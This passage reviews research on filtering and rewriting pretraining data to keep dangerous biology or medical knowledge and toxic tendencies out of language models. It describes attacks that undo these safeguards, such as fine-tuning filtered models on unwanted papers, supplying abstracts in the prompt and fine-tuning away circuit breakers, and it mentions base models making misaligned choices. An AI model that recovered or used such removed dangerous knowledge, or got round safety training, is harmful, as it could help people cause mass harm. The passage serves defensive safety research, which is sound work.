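O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and a 50-billion-token midtraining mix. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons. As a stand-in, they used published research that is related to the subject but fairly harmless. Their filter worked in three steps:

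1. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted topics. The researchers kept 6,178 terms that were fairly specific to such papers, which accounted for at least 40 per cent of each term's occurrences in a set of biology papers.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms and passed more than 90 per cent of the documents without further checks.
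3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, rated the documents that contained at least two of the terms, and the researchers removed those that scored above a threshold.

A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, about 8 per cent of the web documents and 9 per cent of the midtraining documents. In a test, the word list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even with the classifier at both stages, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training.

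Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the standard test for this subject, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on both tests.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in midtraining | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability |
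|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Word list | Word list | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34% | 27% | 58% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35% | 26% | 57% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 37% | 25% | 56% |

Filtering brought the second score down to about chance and left the average score on four benchmarks of general ability roughly unchanged. The filtered models still beat chance on multiple choice, so they had either picked up some of the knowledge or found other ways to guess. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so there was little knowledge to remove.

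### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

Attempts to teach the models the filtered-out knowledge provide stronger evidence. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the unwanted topics. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by post-training methods, which usually fail within several hundred steps.

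One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes text on an unwanted subject. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on the subject. The Wikipedia text was unrelated to the subject and could hardly have taught it, so the circuit-broken model must have kept the knowledge.

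The attack used a small amount of data and compute. Its 305 million tokens were equal to about 0.06 per cent of what the models had trained on, and it took 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be collecting good material, since the datasets and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make.

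Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a paper well when the researchers put its abstract before the question. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up what it doesn't know, although its user could often do the same search.

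The researchers also tried teaching filtered models false biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This often raised the models' test scores instead, perhaps because the vocabulary helped them guess.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole text. If an article on indoor farming mentions food poisoning in one sentence, removing that sentence means deleting a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to train models that learn little medicine but still learn biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge while keeping related subjects.

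They first used features from a sparse autoencoder to label medical tokens in a sample of documents. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and the label could then spread to neighbouring tokens with some medical activation. They trained a small classifier on these labels and applied it to the whole training set. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, they also replaced these tokens with a placeholder.

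Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. At the largest size, the unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the computation used to train the model with document filtering, and a seven-thousandth of that used for the model with token removal. They increase the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so computation grows with the square of the size. The model with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with roughly 20 million weights would. That is smaller than any model in the range they describe, so the exact figure may depend on extrapolation.

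The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. Token filtering also reduced medical ability while harming biology ability less than document filtering did. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored near chance, and their free-response answers were often nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a kind of bacteria.

These results depend on good labels. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Removing more tokens can compensate for a poor classifier, but the model then needs more training to regain its other abilities. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that the filter misses.

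### Why the filter has to last

Rathi and Radford found that the gap filtering leaves in a model's knowledge is not permanent. After enough fine-tuning on medical papers, their filtered models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model.

The speed of recovery also distinguishes missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge, much as it did in Jain and colleagues' experiments with plot twists. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a trained model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. The unlearned model was initially worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones, but improved almost immediately when fine-tuned. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data to catch up as the unlearned model did, while the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times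 as much. *Deep Ignorance* found a much larger advantage for filtering whole documents, perhaps because its filters were designed to err towards removing too much.

None of these studies tested a filter that covered only part of pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* varied how strict the filter was at each stage, and the four filtered models had similar scores. But all four had some filtering at both stages, so the comparison can't show what happens when one stage has none.

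Filtering only the main-stage data would be an informative test. The midtraining mix made up 9 per cent of the tokens but contained about a fifth of the documents that the word list flagged. If midtraining on the unfiltered mix gave the model most of the missing knowledge, filtering the first 500 billion tokens would have achieved little. O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered checkpoints from the end of the main stage, so other researchers could run this test, or filter only the midtraining data, with about a tenth of the compute of a full pretraining run.

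Rathi and Radford say that most of the gains from filtering come early. They conclude that a developer could train a filtered model on the missing material later, without starting again, and offer the more capable version only to trusted users. This plan works only if late data can teach what early data lacked, which also means that a developer who wants to keep the knowledge out has to keep filtering throughout training.

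### When toxic text makes a model easier to control

The case against removing harmful text is that a model may need examples of it to learn to avoid writing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding posts from 4chan, an internet forum with a lot of abusive content, to the training data of models with a billion weights. They kept the amount of clean text the same and raised the share of 4chan posts from zero to 25 per cent, training two models at each level.

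Their explanation concerns how a model stores features when it has more of them than dimensions. Some of the directions must then overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for some harmless feature, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the other direction. In a toy transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more data containing it. If the same happens with toxicity, more toxic text should make it easier to suppress without damaging the rest of the model.

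The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model generated text. The table shows toxicity from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text as a measure of damage to the model.

| Method | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
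| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every method was applied. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than it damaged the clean one. Weak steering left both with nearly the same loss, so it gives a fairer comparison. The 4chan model's advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where weak steering lowered its toxicity to 20.1 and the clean model's to 24.8. Steering worked best when about 10 per cent of the training data was 4chan posts, and the steered models were more toxic when the share was higher.

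The evidence for the explanation is weaker than for the effect. Toxicity probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan posts than in the clean one, although more heads in the 4chan model had very accurate probes. The result is also less useful to a developer who releases a model's weights, because users can leave out the steering and get the more toxic model.

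### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Developers can also keep the information in a harmful document but change how it is presented. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite those rated 1 to 3 with more context. A page about a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They turned the worst pages, rated 4 or 5, into requests followed by refusals, and then into educational texts about why such requests are harmful.

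The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different parts of this data, then gave them all post-training that included safety examples. Afterwards, hardly any harmful requests succeeded, whatever the pretraining data. Success rates differed between the models once the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
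|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly worse than no filtering did. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never met unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. The difference is only 5 points, though, and chance variation between pretraining runs could account for some of it. The fall to 20 per cent is better evidence that rewritten text and examples of refusal help.

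Marking harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining lowered the rate further, to about 8 per cent. Adding the tag only during fine-tuning left it at about 30 per cent. This is evidence that teaching the tag worked better during pretraining than during fine-tuning, but not that it had to be taught early in pretraining.

### Facts a model should lack and behaviour it should avoid

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tried to prevent different things. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests. A model can't work out an unfamiliar laboratory method from unrelated text, but it can write an insult using ordinary words and may need only a few examples in the prompt to do so.

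They tested this idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. These results fit the explanation, but they come from only one pair of small models.

Filtering can also make refusal training easier when the target is knowledge, depending on how the filter works. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer other questions. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

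Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. That wouldn't help with toxicity, because the model has seen the same words in harmless contexts. Probes on filtered models were also worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to teach such a model to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

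The right method depends on whether the danger lies in a document's facts or in the attitude it encourages. If the attitude is the danger, rewriting the document while keeping its facts is useful, and deleting it may leave the model poorly prepared. If the facts themselves are dangerous, keeping them defeats the purpose, and deleting the document may be right. Many subjects involve both, since knowledge that could help someone cause an epidemic may also help a doctor stop one.

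Filtering can still affect tendencies somewhat, though it seems less effective than adding good examples. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing most discussion of AI made the base model's misaligned choices less common, but adding text about well-behaved AI reduced them much more.

### What developers disclose about their filters

Filtering is common, but developers disclose little about how they do it. Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers use at least basic filters, citing 2024 and 2025 documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers, including Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

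The most important missing detail about a filter meant to keep knowledge out is which training stages it covers. A developer could filter web text carefully and then reintroduce the same knowledge through scientific papers in midtraining.

### Ordering data so that later training can be selective

Developers who filter data assume that it is better for an unwanted structure never to form. If the structure is going to form anyway, they might arrange the data so that post-training can change it without affecting other structures. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested this with small two-layer transformers. The models saw four strings of symbols, each followed by either its first or its last symbol, and had to work out which rule applied to a fifth string.

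Half of the models saw the two rules equally often throughout training. The other half started with 90 per cent of one rule and moved gradually to an equal mix. All 100 models trained on the changing mix learned both rules, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on the constant mix. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had learned both rules to refuse one task and keep doing the other. The models trained on the changing mix rarely refused the wrong task, while those trained on the constant mix often did so early in fine-tuning.

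The reason seems to be that the changing-mix models had largely separate circuits for the two tasks, so fine-tuning could change one without disturbing the other. Ablating the second layer's attention in these models reduced accuracy to 2 per cent on copying the first symbol but left it at 99 per cent on copying the last. In the constant-mix models, the same ablation reduced accuracy on both tasks, to 52 per cent and 43 per cent respectively. Across other training settings, models with more specialised circuits also tended to refuse the wrong task less often.

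A second experiment more closely resembled safety training. The models learned invented personal profiles that were supposed to follow rules, such as "everyone called Bob is a builder". In one group, the share of rule-breaking profiles rose from 5 to 80 per cent during pretraining, and in the other it stayed at 40 per cent. After fine-tuning on profiles that followed the rules, both groups almost always followed them when writing freely. But when a prompt required a particular rule, the models that had first seen mostly rule-following profiles were less likely to break it.

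The order of the data therefore had a lasting effect on how the models organised what they learned, as expected if path dependence is high. But later training could still change the structure, and the order of the data made those changes more precise. A developer could try something similar by filtering harmful text out of the early pretraining data but not the late data. Bruijns and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether the effect occurs in larger models, which have to learn many tasks at once.
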